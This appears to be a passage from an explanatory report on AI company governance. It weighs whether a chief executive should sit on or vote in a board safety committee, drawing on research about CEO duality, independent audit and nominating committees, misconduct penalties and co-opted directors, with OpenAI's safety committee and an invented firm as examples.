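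Changing the reporting line makes a larger difference, raising the number of launches stopped from 48 to 68. It would help much less if the chief executive stayed on the committee, because the members would act on only half of the problems they heard about. Even if they heard about every problem, they could stop no more than 50 launches. Changing both the membership and the reporting line therefore stops far more launches than making either change alone.

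Someone who takes the candour argument seriously would dispute the 0.9 in the first row. If employees hold back in front of the chief executive, and she doesn't volunteer bad news, the committee might hear about only 60% of problems while she is a member. It would then stop 30 launches out of 100, and removing her would look much better.

The calculation also treats all problems alike, though an executive might share the minor ones and hide the one that would stop the launch. It leaves out safe launches that the committee stops by mistake, so a committee that blocked everything would score a perfect 1. A company choosing between these arrangements would need to count those false alarms as well.

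### Attending without a vote

The chief executive can make many of her contributions without being a member. A company can invite her to attend as a non-voting guest and hold part of each meeting without her. She can still explain the launch plan, answer questions and offer engineers, and the directors can still notice when she has no good evidence. At Tern, removing her vote would leave three voting members instead of four, so an objection to a launch would need two votes instead of three.

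The chief executive's attendance alone would not make employees more candid, so it matters that part of the meeting is held without her. *Unpacking board culture* recommends that every board meeting end with a session without executives. If the session is held every time, nobody needs to ask for it. The American Hospital Association's *Use and Abuse of Executive Sessions* warns that boards can damage trust if they unexpectedly send the chief executive out and then don't explain what they discussed. The committee's chair could avoid much of this damage by telling her afterwards which subjects came up, without saying who raised them.

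A session at the end lets directors compare their impressions, but by then the safety staff may have given a cautious account in front of the chief executive. A safety committee would do better to question them before she arrives. It should also see several members of the safety group at every meeting, whether or not they have complaints, because the experiment in Bangladesh suggests that meeting only with worried employees reveals who they are. Regular meetings make it somewhat harder to tell who raised a concern, although they won't help much if only one person knows about the problem.

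Employees who give the board information also need protection afterwards. Fama and Jensen expect top managers who do this to keep their jobs unless the board itself agrees to dismiss them. A company could extend this rule to the head of its safety group and apply it to transfers as well as dismissals. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of his job as head of Preparedness about two months after naming him to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Whatever OpenAI's reasons, such a rule would have required the directors to agree to the move.

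Private sessions also have drawbacks. An employee may misunderstand a test, and the chief executive can't correct a claim she never hears. The directors should therefore tell her the substance of any serious concern before they decide. They should also all be present when staff speak. According to *Back Channels in the Boardroom* (2023), side conversations almost always leave some directors with incomplete information, and a committee whose chair collects concerns by phone would have that problem.

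It is less obvious whether the chief executive should be present for the vote. Directors may hesitate to oppose her openly, and Malenko notes anecdotal evidence that those who dissent without allies face pressure to resign. But in Malenko's model, this fear can improve the discussion beforehand. A director who doesn't want to be the only one voting no has a strong reason to persuade the others first. With a secret ballot, that director might vote no without ever explaining the problem. If Tern's committee votes after the chief executive has left, its chair should ask each director to state any doubts before anyone votes.

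## What does research on chief executives who also chair the board show?

Researchers have argued for decades about CEO duality, where the chief executive also chairs the board. If duality were clearly harmful, there would be reason to worry about a chief executive's seat on a safety committee too, although the seat brings less power. OpenAI did not have CEO duality when Sam Altman sat on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because Bret Taylor chaired the board.

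The usual complaint about duality, where the chief executive also chairs the board, is that chief executives review their own work. An official of a London directors' association described this as "in effect marking his own exam papers". Brickley, Coles and Jarrell (1997) quote the remark in *Leadership structure* but defend the practice. They found that one person held both posts at 535 of 661 large American companies (81%) in 1988. Duality has since become less common, with a figure of 46% of S&P companies at the end of 2025, according to FCLTGlobal's *CEO Tenure is More Important than the CEO-Chair Debate* (2026).

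### Profits and share prices

Most of the research is about whether having the chief executive also chair the board makes companies more or less profitable. Individual studies disagree, so several teams have used meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies to estimate an overall relationship. This reduces the influence of chance but doesn't correct flaws that the original studies share.

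*Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) found little consistency in earlier results. According to *The Influence of Learning and Bargaining on CEO-Chair Duality* (Jayaraman, Nanda and Ryan, 2016), the 1998 review combined 31 studies and concluded that having the chief executive also chair the board did not affect performance.

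Three years later, Rhoades, Rechner and Sundaramurthy (2001) reached a different conclusion in *A Meta‐analysis of Board Leadership Structure and Financial Performance*, which covered 22 samples and 5,751 companies. They found a statistically significant relationship between separating the posts and performance, which varied with the context of the study. A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but the relationship can still be too small to matter to investors.

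Krause, Semadeni and Cannella, in *CEO Duality*, reviewed the field in 2014. Jayaraman and colleagues give a tally of the performance studies in that review:

| Finding on duality and performance | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| No relationship | 33.3% |
| Duality goes with better performance | 16.7% |
| Duality goes with worse performance | 16.7% |
| Better performance, but only in some circumstances | 19.4% |
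| Worse performance, but only in some circumstances | 13.9% |

A tally like this gives a small, careless study the same weight as a large, careful one. Still, such an even split would be odd if duality had a large effect in either direction. Krause and colleagues concluded that boards should remain free to choose whether to combine the two roles.

Research outside the United States is also inconclusive. Van Essen, van Oosterhout and Carney (2011) combined 86 studies from nine Asian countries and found very limited evidence that a board's make-up directly affects financial performance. *Meta-analysis on board independence and CEO duality* (Peng, Mutlu and van Essen, 2025) reports that earlier papers on China have generally not supported the case against having the chief executive chair the board.

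The newest of these meta-analyses, *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance* (Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues, 2026), covers 139 studies and 45,889 companies. The researchers found some statistically significant correlations between board characteristics and performance, but judged them too small to be meaningful. The boards' activities mattered more. Boards that concentrated on supplying advice and contacts tended to encourage strategic risk-taking and better financial results, while those that concentrated on monitoring management could limit both.

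An average close to zero may mean that duality rarely matters, or that it helps some companies about as much as it hurts others. Researchers who favour the second explanation haven't agreed on which companies benefit. One study found that duality went with higher market values at complex companies and lower values at simple ones. Another found that the share prices of large companies, which are usually complex, rose when they split the posts.

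### Why some companies combine the posts

Companies whose chief executive also chairs the board already differ from other companies in ways that can affect comparisons of their results. Many American companies have used a routine called "passing the baton", in which a retiring chief executive stays on as chair while the successor runs the company on probation. If the successor does well, the old chair leaves and the successor also becomes chair.

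Brickley and colleagues followed 50 chief executives who had been in the job for less than three years in 1988 and did not chair their boards. Over the next five years, 24 of them became chair, and seven lost the job and had no seat on the board. The 24 had delivered a median stock return of 5.4% a year before their promotion, while the seven had lost 28.4% a year. Anyone who compared companies with and without a combined chair and chief executive at a single moment could therefore credit the combined role with good results that came before it.

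Comparing the same company before and after the promotion can produce the opposite mistake. In Jayaraman and colleagues' mathematical model, a company's result in each period is the chief executive's ability plus luck. The directors can't see ability, so they estimate it with a weighted average of their original expectation and the results they observe. The more results depend on luck, the more weight they give to their original expectation.

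Suppose directors expect a new chief executive to earn a 10% return, and she earns 16%. If ability and luck contribute equally to the differences between results, the best estimate of her ability is halfway between, or 13%. The directors are impressed and make her chair. Even if chairing the board has no effect on how she runs the company, her expected return the next year is 13%, three points lower than before.

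Jayaraman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem using more than 18,000 annual observations of companies from 1995 to 2010. They compared companies that had promoted their chief executives to chair with others that had performed equally well beforehand but had not done so. In the published version, *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality* (2021), profits did not fall relative to the comparison group. Stock returns began to fall after two years in industries where companies closely resemble each other, but not in more varied industries. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge in this version that chief executives may become hard to remove or overrule over time.

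Companies that separate the posts often don't have an independent chair either. In Brickley and colleagues' sample, 76 of the 93 companies that separated them had a chair who was a founder or a current or former executive of the company or an affiliate. Studies from this period therefore mostly compared chief executives who chaired the board with chief executives whose predecessors chaired it, which is a poor test of independent oversight.

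Brickley and colleagues also argue that duality must suit most large companies, because such a common practice would be unlikely to survive competition if it wasted money. That argument is weaker now that the share of large companies with duality has fallen from 81% to about half, although conditions may have changed, and shareholders and regulators have pressed companies to split the posts. Krause and Semadeni (2013), in *Do Boards Think and Act Like Organization Theorists?*, tested a theory of when companies should combine the posts and found that S&P 500 boards did the opposite of what it prescribes. Either the theory is wrong or many boards choose badly, so a board's choice of arrangement is weak evidence that it works.

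### What a separate chair costs

Brickley and colleagues' defence of combining the two roles starts from the drawbacks of separating them, which they think reformers overlooked. They argue that the chief executive has to pass on a great deal of specialised knowledge to a separate chair, and some of it gets lost. The chair may also misuse the post, so someone has to monitor the chair. Two leaders may become rivals or make it harder to tell who is to blame for failures. A company that always appoints an outsider as chair also can't use the post to reward a successful new chief executive.

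The few independent chairs in the sample fit this account. At the 11 financial companies with one, the chair had on average served on the board for 17.5 years and owned 2.7% of the stock. These chairs knew the company and stood to lose money if it did badly. None of the larger companies in the sample had an independent chair without special ties to the business.

Reformers found little support in the performance figures. In 1988, the median return on capital was 15.2% at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and 13.8% at other companies. Over the next three years, the two groups were almost equal, at 12.6% and 12.4%. Most of the differences disappeared when Brickley and colleagues compared companies with others in the same industry.

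They also looked at how share prices reacted when companies split or combined the posts of chief executive and chair between 1984 and 1991. If splitting the posts were clearly better, prices should have risen when companies announced a split and fallen when they announced a combination. Over the two days around each announcement, the average change beyond normal market movements was 0.72% for the 102 companies that split the posts and 0.14% for the 162 that combined them. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

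Among companies with no other news on the same days, those that split the posts of chief executive and chair lost 0.71% on average, but this loss was statistically significant in only one of three tests. Investors may have expected many of the changes, since most were steps in an ordinary succession. A split can also signal trouble at a company, which would lower its share price even if investors liked the new arrangement.

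### Trade deals and new governance rules

Researchers can separate the effect of duality from the reasons companies choose it by studying an event that companies didn't control. Yang and Zhao (2014), in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, used a sudden change in competition. *When Does CEO Duality Add Value?*, an earlier working paper with the same design, explains the method.

The working paper tracks the performance of 424 large American companies from 1984 to 1993, before and after the free trade agreement between Canada and the United States took effect in 1989. The agreement's passage was uncertain until Canada's general election in late 1988. The paper compares companies whose chief executive also chaired the board in 1988 with those where different people held the two roles. It measures performance by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets.

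The method is called differences-in-differences. Suppose that Tobin's Q rises by 10% after the agreement at companies with duality and by 4% at the others. Researchers treat the 4% as the effect of whatever was happening to all companies, such as a rising stock market, and attribute the remaining six percentage points to duality. Comparing each company with its own past removes fixed differences between the groups.

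The actual estimate in the working paper was also 6.0%. It rose to 12.2% when the calculation excluded industries in which Canadian imports were already free of American tariffs. This fits the explanation that a single leader can decide faster, and that speed becomes more valuable as competition grows.

The result depends on the assumption that the two groups would likely have responded in the same way if not for duality. Chief executives who already held both posts by 1988 may have earned them by being better at handling new competitors, although the working paper reports similar results after allowing for career stage. It also cautions that an event that made entrenched executives more harmful to their companies might have favoured separating the two posts.

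In 1992, the Cadbury Committee's code of good practice called on British companies to split the posts of chief executive and chair. *When Does CEO Duality Add Value?* reports that a study of 1,124 industrial companies found no improvement in performance afterwards. Jayaraman and colleagues describe two other studies. One found that chief executives became more likely to lose their jobs for poor performance after the code appeared, especially at companies that adopted it. The other attributed improvements in performance to the independent directors that companies added, and found no effect from splitting the posts.

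The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to rules requiring listed companies in the United States to have mostly independent boards. *CEO Duality and Firm Performance: Does Economic Policy Uncertainty Mediate the Relation?* (2018) reports that the law reduced performance at companies where different people served as chief executive and chair, and that combining the posts lessened the decline. A chief executive who chairs the board may do less harm, or more good, when most other directors are independent, in which case the effect of combining the posts would vary from board to board.

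### Misconduct and safety violations

Research on misconduct is more useful for judging safety oversight than research on financial performance, because a company can make money while breaking the law. *Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (Neville, Byron and colleagues, 2019) combined 135 studies from more than 20 countries and found that companies with more independent boards generally had less misconduct. The relationship was stronger in countries with less corruption.

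Companies with a separate chair also had less misconduct, according to White's *Study: Board Independence Protects Firms from Corporate Misconduct*, an account published by Lehigh University, where two of the researchers work. Independent audit committees, which oversee financial reporting, had the strongest link to lower misconduct. The overall link between board independence and misconduct was not strong. It was about twice as strong as the one other researchers had found between independence and financial performance, which is very weak.

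In *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct*, Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski (2022) matched governance records for 2,844 listed American non-financial companies with a database of penalties from cases brought by regulators and prosecutors. After allowing for industry, size, profits and other differences, companies whose chief executive also chaired the board had roughly 5% more violations in the following year. Three years later, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

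They then repeated the analysis for each kind of violation. The estimates below are for the total value of penalties on a logarithmic scale, and a positive number means higher penalties at companies with duality. The standard error measures the uncertainty in each estimate. As a rule of thumb, an estimate must be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Kind of violation | Estimate for duality | Standard error |
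|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.300 | 0.074 |
| Government contracting | 0.161 | 0.042 |
| Environment | 0.139 | 0.069 |
| Financial | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Employment | 0.015 | 0.069 |
| Health care | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| Competition | −0.006 | 0.029 |
| Consumer protection | −0.069 | 0.043 |

Having the chief executive chair the board is most strongly linked to safety penalties. If the link is causal, a chief executive who chairs the board may weaken the board's attention to physical danger even where profits don't suffer. The figures shouldn't be read as simple percentage increases, because only 988 of the companies had any violation.

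There are good reasons to doubt that duality causes the extra penalties. When Eugster and colleagues compared companies that had committed violations with ones that hadn't, matching them by industry, size and stock market valuation, most of the link disappeared. In three of the four versions of this test, they found no significant relationship with duality, and in the fourth they found a weak one for the number of violations. They did not report the matched test separately for safety, so the safety link might have remained.

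Eugster and colleagues also knew when authorities imposed a penalty but not when the company broke the law, so a chief executive may have become chair in between. The database leaves out violations that nobody detected, so a company with a vigilant board could look worse than one whose board never found its problems.

Such links can be misleading. Eugster and colleagues also found that companies with a committee for corporate social responsibility had higher penalties than companies without one. They suggest that companies in trouble create these committees in response, which is more plausible than the committees causing the violations. The same could happen with safety committees at AI companies, since OpenAI created the SSC just after a public dispute about its commitment to safety.

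Eugster and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found chief executives more often chaired the board at companies that committed accounting fraud. Farber published one in 2005, and Chen and colleagues published the other, on Chinese companies, in 2006. In their own data, Eugster and colleagues found no clear link between the dual role and financial penalties. But they had only 151 financial violations, compared with 14,809 safety violations, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

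### What applies to a safety committee

The most relevant evidence comes from studies cited in *When Does CEO Duality Add Value?*, in which chief executives who also chaired the board were less likely to lose their jobs after poor performance. A board that hesitates to dismiss its chair may also hesitate to delay a product that the chair wants to launch. But a chief executive who only sits on a safety committee doesn't lead the directors who decide on dismissal, so sitting on the committee should cause less hesitation than chairing the board would.

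The financial results apply much less to safety committees, because they measure what shareholders gain. In a study of profits, a six-week delay would count as a mistake even if it prevented an attack on a hospital. Hasija and colleagues found that close monitoring can discourage risk-taking, which is bad for many investors, but a safety committee exists to discourage certain risks.

A leader who can respond quickly to competitors may raise a company's value, which is the advantage Yang and Zhao measure in their trade agreement study. At an AI company, the same speed could also put the public in more danger, if the company responds to a competitor's release by releasing its own model before the safety staff have finished testing it.

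Most of the companies studied were listed on a stock exchange. Brickley and colleagues point out that large shareholders and the threat of a takeover can restrain a chief executive even when the board doesn't. OpenAI's nonprofit control rules out a hostile takeover, so a powerful chief executive there could face fewer outside checks.

Duality's small average effect on profits also doesn't show that a chief executive's seat on the safety committee is harmless. Duality affects everything a board does, from pay to acquisitions, and its effects on different decisions may cancel out. At Tern, the invented AI company, the chief executive's vote on a dangerous model could matter a great deal without showing up in that year's profits.

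Brickley and colleagues' point about knowledge does apply to safety committees. The independent chairs they studied at financial companies had typically spent many years on the board. Zico Kolter had been an OpenAI director for only about a month when he became chair of the Safety and Security Committee, so he had to learn how the company worked from the people he was supposed to oversee.

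## Does closing a board committee to executives improve its oversight?

American stock exchanges bar executives from several board committees, but not from safety committees. Researchers have compared companies that kept executives off the restricted committees with companies that didn't, and have tracked what changed when new rules forced executives out. These studies are more relevant to safety committee seats than research on who chairs the board, but nearly all of them measure accounts, pay and share prices rather than harm to the public.

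### Committees that executives can't join

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act led to a rule that bars exchanges from listing a company unless its audit committee is independent. eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* gives the current text. Every committee member must be a director, and none may accept a fee from the company except for serving on the board and its committees. This excludes everyone on the payroll, including the chief executive.

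The rule also gives the committee its own sources of information. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, who reports directly to it. It must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about the accounts, and it can hire lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. The NYSE also requires the committee to meet periodically with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditors separately, because joint meetings may bring fewer problems to light. Executives have no vote on the committee, but they still take part in much of its work.

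The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended federal requirements to the committee that sets executives' pay. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, to have exchanges adopt independence standards for the committee's members, according to the SEC's *Listing Standards for Compensation Committees and Compensation Advisers* (2012). The NYSE also requires companies to have a fully independent committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq puts independent directors in charge of both pay and nominations, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Nasdaq director independence standards rule 5605* (2026).

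Banks have a looser rule for the committee most like a safety committee. According to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025), bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets must have a board committee that approves policies for managing risk, and one member must have experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms. For smaller banks in this group, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires a chair who has not worked for the company in the past three years and has no close relative among its executives, but it does not require this of the other members.

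| Committee | Who may sit on it | Main source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Independent directors only | Sarbanes-Oxley Act and exchange rules |
| Executive pay | Independent directors only | Dodd-Frank Act and exchange rules |
| Nominations (NYSE) | Independent directors only | Exchange rules |
| Risk, at large banks | The chair must be independent | Federal Reserve rules |
| Safety | Anyone the board chooses | No general rule |

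OpenAI's original Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had four directors and was structured much like a bank's risk committee, with Bret Taylor as chair and the chief executive as an ordinary member. An audit committee with the same membership would have broken the listing rules.

The listing rules also have exceptions that could matter to an AI company going public. An audit committee needs only one independent member on the day of listing, a majority within about 90 days and full independence within about a year. If another company or a group holds more than half of the votes for directors, the NYSE doesn't require independent pay and nominating committees, though the audit committee must still be independent. A business controlled by a nonprofit, as OpenAI's is, might qualify for this exception.

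In August 2026, the NYSE proposed extending the time newly listed companies have to set up an internal audit department from one year to five, according to Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026). Companies had complained about the cost and effort of building the department while they were still growing. Under the proposal, an audit committee could be fully independent for four years before it had internal auditors to question.

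### Why safety committees have no such rule

Regulators mostly wrote committee rules in response to financial scandals. The SEC and the NYSE first called for separate audit committees after a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins came to light in 1938 (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, *Death by Committee?*). The NYSE didn't require independent audit committees until 1977, according to Regner's *Enterprise risk management considerations are opening questions about committee structure* (2023).

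In OnBoard's *The Public Company Series Podcast*, Paul Washington, who heads the Society for Corporate Governance, traces the current set of three committees to the Enron and WorldCom scandals. He says reformers blamed the scandals on boards that had failed to control self-interested managers, so they put independent directors in charge of the accounts, pay and nominations. No comparable scandal led the exchanges to do the same for product safety.

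Exchanges also exist to serve investors, who can lose money when a company publishes false accounts. Governments usually deal with harm to the wider public through laws about particular products, and a few have begun to write such laws for AI.

The NYSE applies the same division to risk. In its commentary, it calls assessing and managing risk "the job of the CEO and senior management". The audit committee has to discuss the company's main financial risks and its policies for assessing and managing risk, but another committee can handle the rest. The NYSE doesn't restrict who may sit on that committee. A general rule would also be hard to write, because a software company and a chemical manufacturer need very different kinds of safety review, and many listed companies have little need for a safety committee.

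The lack of a rule against executives sitting on safety committees mainly reflects which disasters regulators were responding to and whom they were trying to protect, so it isn't evidence that the practice is harmless.

### Audit committees and manipulated profits

Managers can make profits look higher or lower by changing when they record income and costs. Klein (2000), in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, looked for signs of this in 687 observations of S&P 500 companies from 1992 and 1993, when stock exchanges' committee requirements were still vague.

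The method starts from accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash it takes in. A company that delivers goods in December and gets paid in January has a December profit without the December cash. Some accruals are normal, so Klein used a formula to predict them:

accruals ÷ assets = a × (1 ÷ assets) + b × (change in sales ÷ assets) + c × (plant and equipment ÷ assets) + remainder

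Klein estimated a, b and c separately for each industry and year. The remainder is the part of a company's accruals that its growth and equipment don't explain. On average, b was 0.03 and c was −0.08. Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets and $500 million in plant and equipment, and its sales rose by $200 million. Without the first term, which is tiny, the formula predicts accruals of 0.03 × 0.2 − 0.08 × 0.5 = −0.034 of assets, or minus $34 million. If the actual figure is minus $10 million, the company has $24 million of unexplained accruals, and its profit may be overstated by that amount.

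Klein treated large remainders in either direction as signs of manipulation, because managers sometimes have reasons to understate profits too. The table shows how the size of the remainder varied with the makeup of the board's committees, after adjusting for company size, debt, changes in profit and other differences. The percentages are converted from Klein's estimates, which are on a logarithmic scale.

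| Arrangement | Size of unexplained accruals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the audit committee independent | 32% smaller | Yes |
| Entire audit committee independent | 4% larger | No |
| Chief executive on the pay committee, or no such committee | 46% to 57% larger | Yes, though weakly in one version |
| Chief executive on the nominating committee, or no such committee | 17% to 26% larger | Weakly, in one of five versions |
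| Outside holder of at least 5% of the shares on the audit committee | 60% to 64% smaller | Yes |

Moving from a minority to a majority of independent members was associated with smaller unexplained accruals, but replacing the last non-independent member made no detectable difference. The published version, *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (Klein, 2002), found a broader link between independence and lower unexplained accruals for both boards and audit committees. The effects were again largest when independent directors were in the minority.

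Klein's data are weak evidence that one executive on a committee of four does no harm, because the non-independent members were rarely executives. Current employees filled only 1.4% of audit committee seats. Another 19% went to people such as former employees, relatives of the chief executive and business partners. Only about 2% of the companies had the chief executive on the audit committee, which is too few to show what effect this has.

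The pay committee result concerns chief executives more directly, because they sat on a committee with power over their own pay. They may have manipulated profits to raise their bonuses. Or, as Klein suggests, a board that lets its chief executive help set pay may be too friendly in general. The result was no longer statistically significant when Klein included the chief executive's shareholdings in the calculation, and companies whose chief executives held more shares had more unexplained accruals. The chief executive's financial stake may therefore have mattered more than the committee seat.

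Large shareholders had much to lose from false accounts, but they sat on the audit committee in only 1.7% of the observations, or about 12 cases, so the result for them may be largely due to chance. Still, it raises a problem for safety committees. An independent director with no stake in the launch has little reason to approve a dangerous model, but may also have little personal reason to spend a weekend reading test results.

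### Letting the chief executive choose the directors

A chief executive can influence every committee by helping to choose who joins the board. In Klein's data, 52% of companies either had the chief executive on the nominating committee or had no such committee and left the choice to the full board.

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, found that when the chief executive was involved in selecting directors, companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest, such as business ties to the company. Share prices also reacted less favourably to the appointment of independent directors. Investors apparently expected less from a director whom the chief executive had helped to pick, even one who met the formal test of independence.

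Companies that give their chief executive a role in nominations may also differ from other companies in other ways. A powerful founder might insist on joining the nominating committee and on having friendly directors, and might get friendly directors even without a seat on the committee. The share price reaction is harder to explain this way, but investors could have been reacting to the founder's overall power.

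In *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements*, Carcello, Neal and colleagues (2011) studied restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. They found that companies whose audit committees were independent and had financial expertise were less likely to restate their accounts, but only if the chief executive had no formal part in choosing directors.

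This evidence is among the most useful for judging a safety committee, because audit committees lost their apparent advantage even when the chief executives didn't sit on them. At Tern, the invented AI company, the chief executive proposed two of the safety committee's three independent members. Taking her off the committee would leave those two in place. Adding a machine learning professor might not help much either if she chose the professor.

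Financial restatements and penalties for misconduct show only the problems that someone found, so a careless committee can keep a clean record for years. Safety incidents are a similarly limited measure, since a committee may approve a dangerous model that happens not to cause one.

### Committees where insiders seem to help

Having executives as members may improve some committees. In *Firm Performance and Board Committee Structure*, Klein (1998) found little connection between the overall make-up of boards and company performance, but companies with a higher share of inside directors on their finance and investment committees had better profits and stock market results. Companies that greatly increased that share also had higher stock returns and returns on investment than companies that reduced it.

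Klein, following Fama and Jensen, attributes the improvement in returns to insiders' knowledge of which long-term investments are promising. But returns improved in the same period that committee membership changed, so the better results could have led to the change in membership. A company that is doing well may reward its executives with committee seats.

Later evidence points the other way. *The Upside of Finance Committees and Why Firms Create Them* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes its authors' study, which found that fully independent finance committees were associated with more efficient investment and better merger results. Executives may supply good information about a merger, but they may also want it because it would give them a larger company to run. The two studies don't show which effect is stronger.

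Some of a safety committee's work resembles an investment committee's, in that an executive's knowledge is valuable and the conflict of interest is small. When the committee discusses which dangers to study next year or how many engineers the testing team needs, the chief executive and the other directors mostly want the same thing, and the chief executive knows far more about what the company can do.

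Approving a launch is more like auditing accounts, because managers prepare the evidence and benefit if it looks good, and the committee has to decide whether to trust it. The chief executive may also have a financial interest in the decision, as on a pay committee, if a successful launch would raise the value of their shares. The case for keeping the chief executive out of the vote is therefore much stronger for this part of the committee's work.

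A safety committee also has less support than an audit committee. The listing rules guarantee an audit committee an outside auditor who reports directly to it, and auditors share a large body of standards for checking accounts. A board that copies only the membership rule for its safety committee would leave out much of what makes an audit committee effective. Tern's directors could hire and pay the outside assessor themselves, as an audit committee does with its auditor, so that they received the findings directly instead of through Tern's lawyers.

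A board could also let the chief executive join discussions of research and budgets but not reviews of particular launches. Budgets affect launches, however. If the chief executive persuades the committee in January that four testers are enough, those testers may not have found a problem with a product by the time the committee reviews its launch in May.

### When new rules forced companies to change

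All the comparisons so far involve companies that chose the makeup of their own committees. Guo and Masulis (2015), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, could make a better comparison because new NYSE and Nasdaq rules in 2003 required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and tightened the requirements for committees. Some companies already complied, but others had to add independent directors or make their nominating committees fully independent, whether or not they wanted to.

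Guo and Masulis looked at how strongly a chief executive's risk of dismissal depended on the company's results. A board that monitors its chief executive well should be much more likely to dismiss them after bad years than after good ones. Guo and Masulis compared how this pattern changed at companies that the rules forced to reorganise with how it changed at companies that already complied.

The invented figures below illustrate how the differences-in-differences method from the trade agreement study applies to this link between results and dismissal. They give the chance that a board dismisses its chief executive in a given year.

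| | After good results | After bad results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to change, before the rules | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Had to change, after the rules | 2% | 7% | 5 points |
| Already complied, before the rules | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Already complied, after the rules | 2% | 7% | 5 points |

The gap grew by three percentage points at the companies that had to change and by one point at the others, so the estimated effect is two points.

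In the real data, dismissals became more closely tied to poor performance at the companies the rules forced to change. Nominating committees mattered even where most of the board was already independent. The effect was larger at companies whose chief executive had previously sat on the nominating committee, and at companies without a large outside shareholder to keep watch.

This is the best causal evidence that closing a committee to the chief executive can change what a board does. It suggests that the chief executive's seat can matter even when independent directors hold most of the others. The companies didn't choose the date of the reform, so the result can't easily be explained by struggling boards deciding to reorganise.

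Some doubts remain because the companies that had to change were different to begin with and might have responded differently to the scandals of the time even without the new rules. Many also had to make several changes at once. A nominating committee has lasting influence over the whole board because it chooses the people who will later decide whether to dismiss the chief executive. A safety committee has no such power, so removing the chief executive from it would probably change the balance of the board less.

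The finding shows that directors became more willing to dismiss chief executives for poor financial results. A safety committee also needs directors who will act against the chief executive, but the finding doesn't show that these directors acted for the right reasons or would review safety well. Such dismissals could even increase the danger, because a chief executive who expects to lose the job after a bad year has more reason to launch a model on time.

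### What the other directors stop hearing

The same wave of reform may have made it harder for directors to learn what was going on. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021) found in *Death by committee?* that committees whose formal members were all outside directors accounted for 25% of all director meetings on American boards in 1996 and 45% in 2010.

In an earlier version, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2016) found evidence that this shift created barriers to communication between inside and independent directors. Average Tobin's Q, the measure of company value in the trade agreement study, fell by 4.1% after the reforms. They concluded that moving so much work into these committees didn't appear to have made companies more valuable. *Do board committees hinder decision-making?*, an account from UNSW BusinessThink at the university where Tumarkin works, goes further and links committees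 made up only of outsiders to worse long-run performance.

Closing a committee to executives might not improve its oversight, for two plausible reasons. *The changing nature of corporate board activity*, a preliminary paper on the same topic, points out that independent directors who spend more of their time in closed committees have fewer chances to question managers. And if those directors know little about the company, giving them sole charge of a subject may make decisions worse. The second reason resembles the friendly-boards model, in which the chief executive tells strict directors less.

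The fall in Tobin's Q is weaker evidence than it looks, because share prices in the years after the reforms also reflected other changes in the economy. A committee whose formal members are all outsiders can also invite executives to every meeting, so counting these committees' meetings doesn't show how often they met without executives.

The results don't contradict those of Guo and Masulis, since boards may have become better at disciplining chief executives but worse at exchanging information with them. If a safety committee works the same way, removing the chief executive makes it more important for the committee to have a reporting line that bypasses them. The committee also has to tell the rest of the board what it has learned, or the directors who could support it in a dispute will hear mainly the chief executive's version.

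### Independent directors who joined after the chief executive

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tried to measure loyalty that the listing rules miss. They measured co-option as the share of directors who joined the board after the current chief executive took office.

At companies with more co-opted directors, meaning those who joined the board after the chief executive took office, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after poor performance. They were also paid more, without a matching increase in how closely their pay followed results, and their companies invested more. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive was a better predictor of how strictly a board monitored than the overall share of independent directors.

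Counting directors who joined under the current chief executive ("co-opted" directors) as independent can make a reform look more effective than it is. Suppose a board has ten members, and the only four independent directors joined before the current chief executive. New rules require an independent majority, so two independent directors replace two insiders. The independent share rises from 40% to 60%, but both newcomers are co-opted, so the share who are independent and not co-opted is still 40%.

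Co-option also rises as time passes. A successful chief executive keeps the job for years while older directors retire, so a company with a co-opted board often has a chief executive whom few directors would want to dismiss anyway. Coles and colleagues allowed for differences such as length of service, but directors' loyalty is hard to separate completely from their satisfaction with the chief executive's performance. Newcomers may also owe their seats to a search firm or a large investor rather than to the chief executive.

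Co-option can be a crude measure when applied to a single company. Three of the four members of OpenAI's SSC in September 2024, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and Zico Kolter, count as co-opted because they joined the board that year, after Sam Altman returned as chief executive. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, had voted to fire Altman.

The newcomers' dates of appointment don't show who proposed them or how willing they are to oppose Altman, but they do show that neither can be inferred from the committee's formal independence. A company could help outsiders judge by disclosing who first suggested each member and whether the chief executive had a vote on the appointment.

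As a precaution, a board could reserve at least one safety committee seat for a director who joined before the current chief executive, or let independent directors alone choose the committee's members. The reserved seat works only until the directors who qualify for it leave the board. Letting independent directors choose doesn't have that limit, but those who are themselves co-opted may choose people much like themselves.

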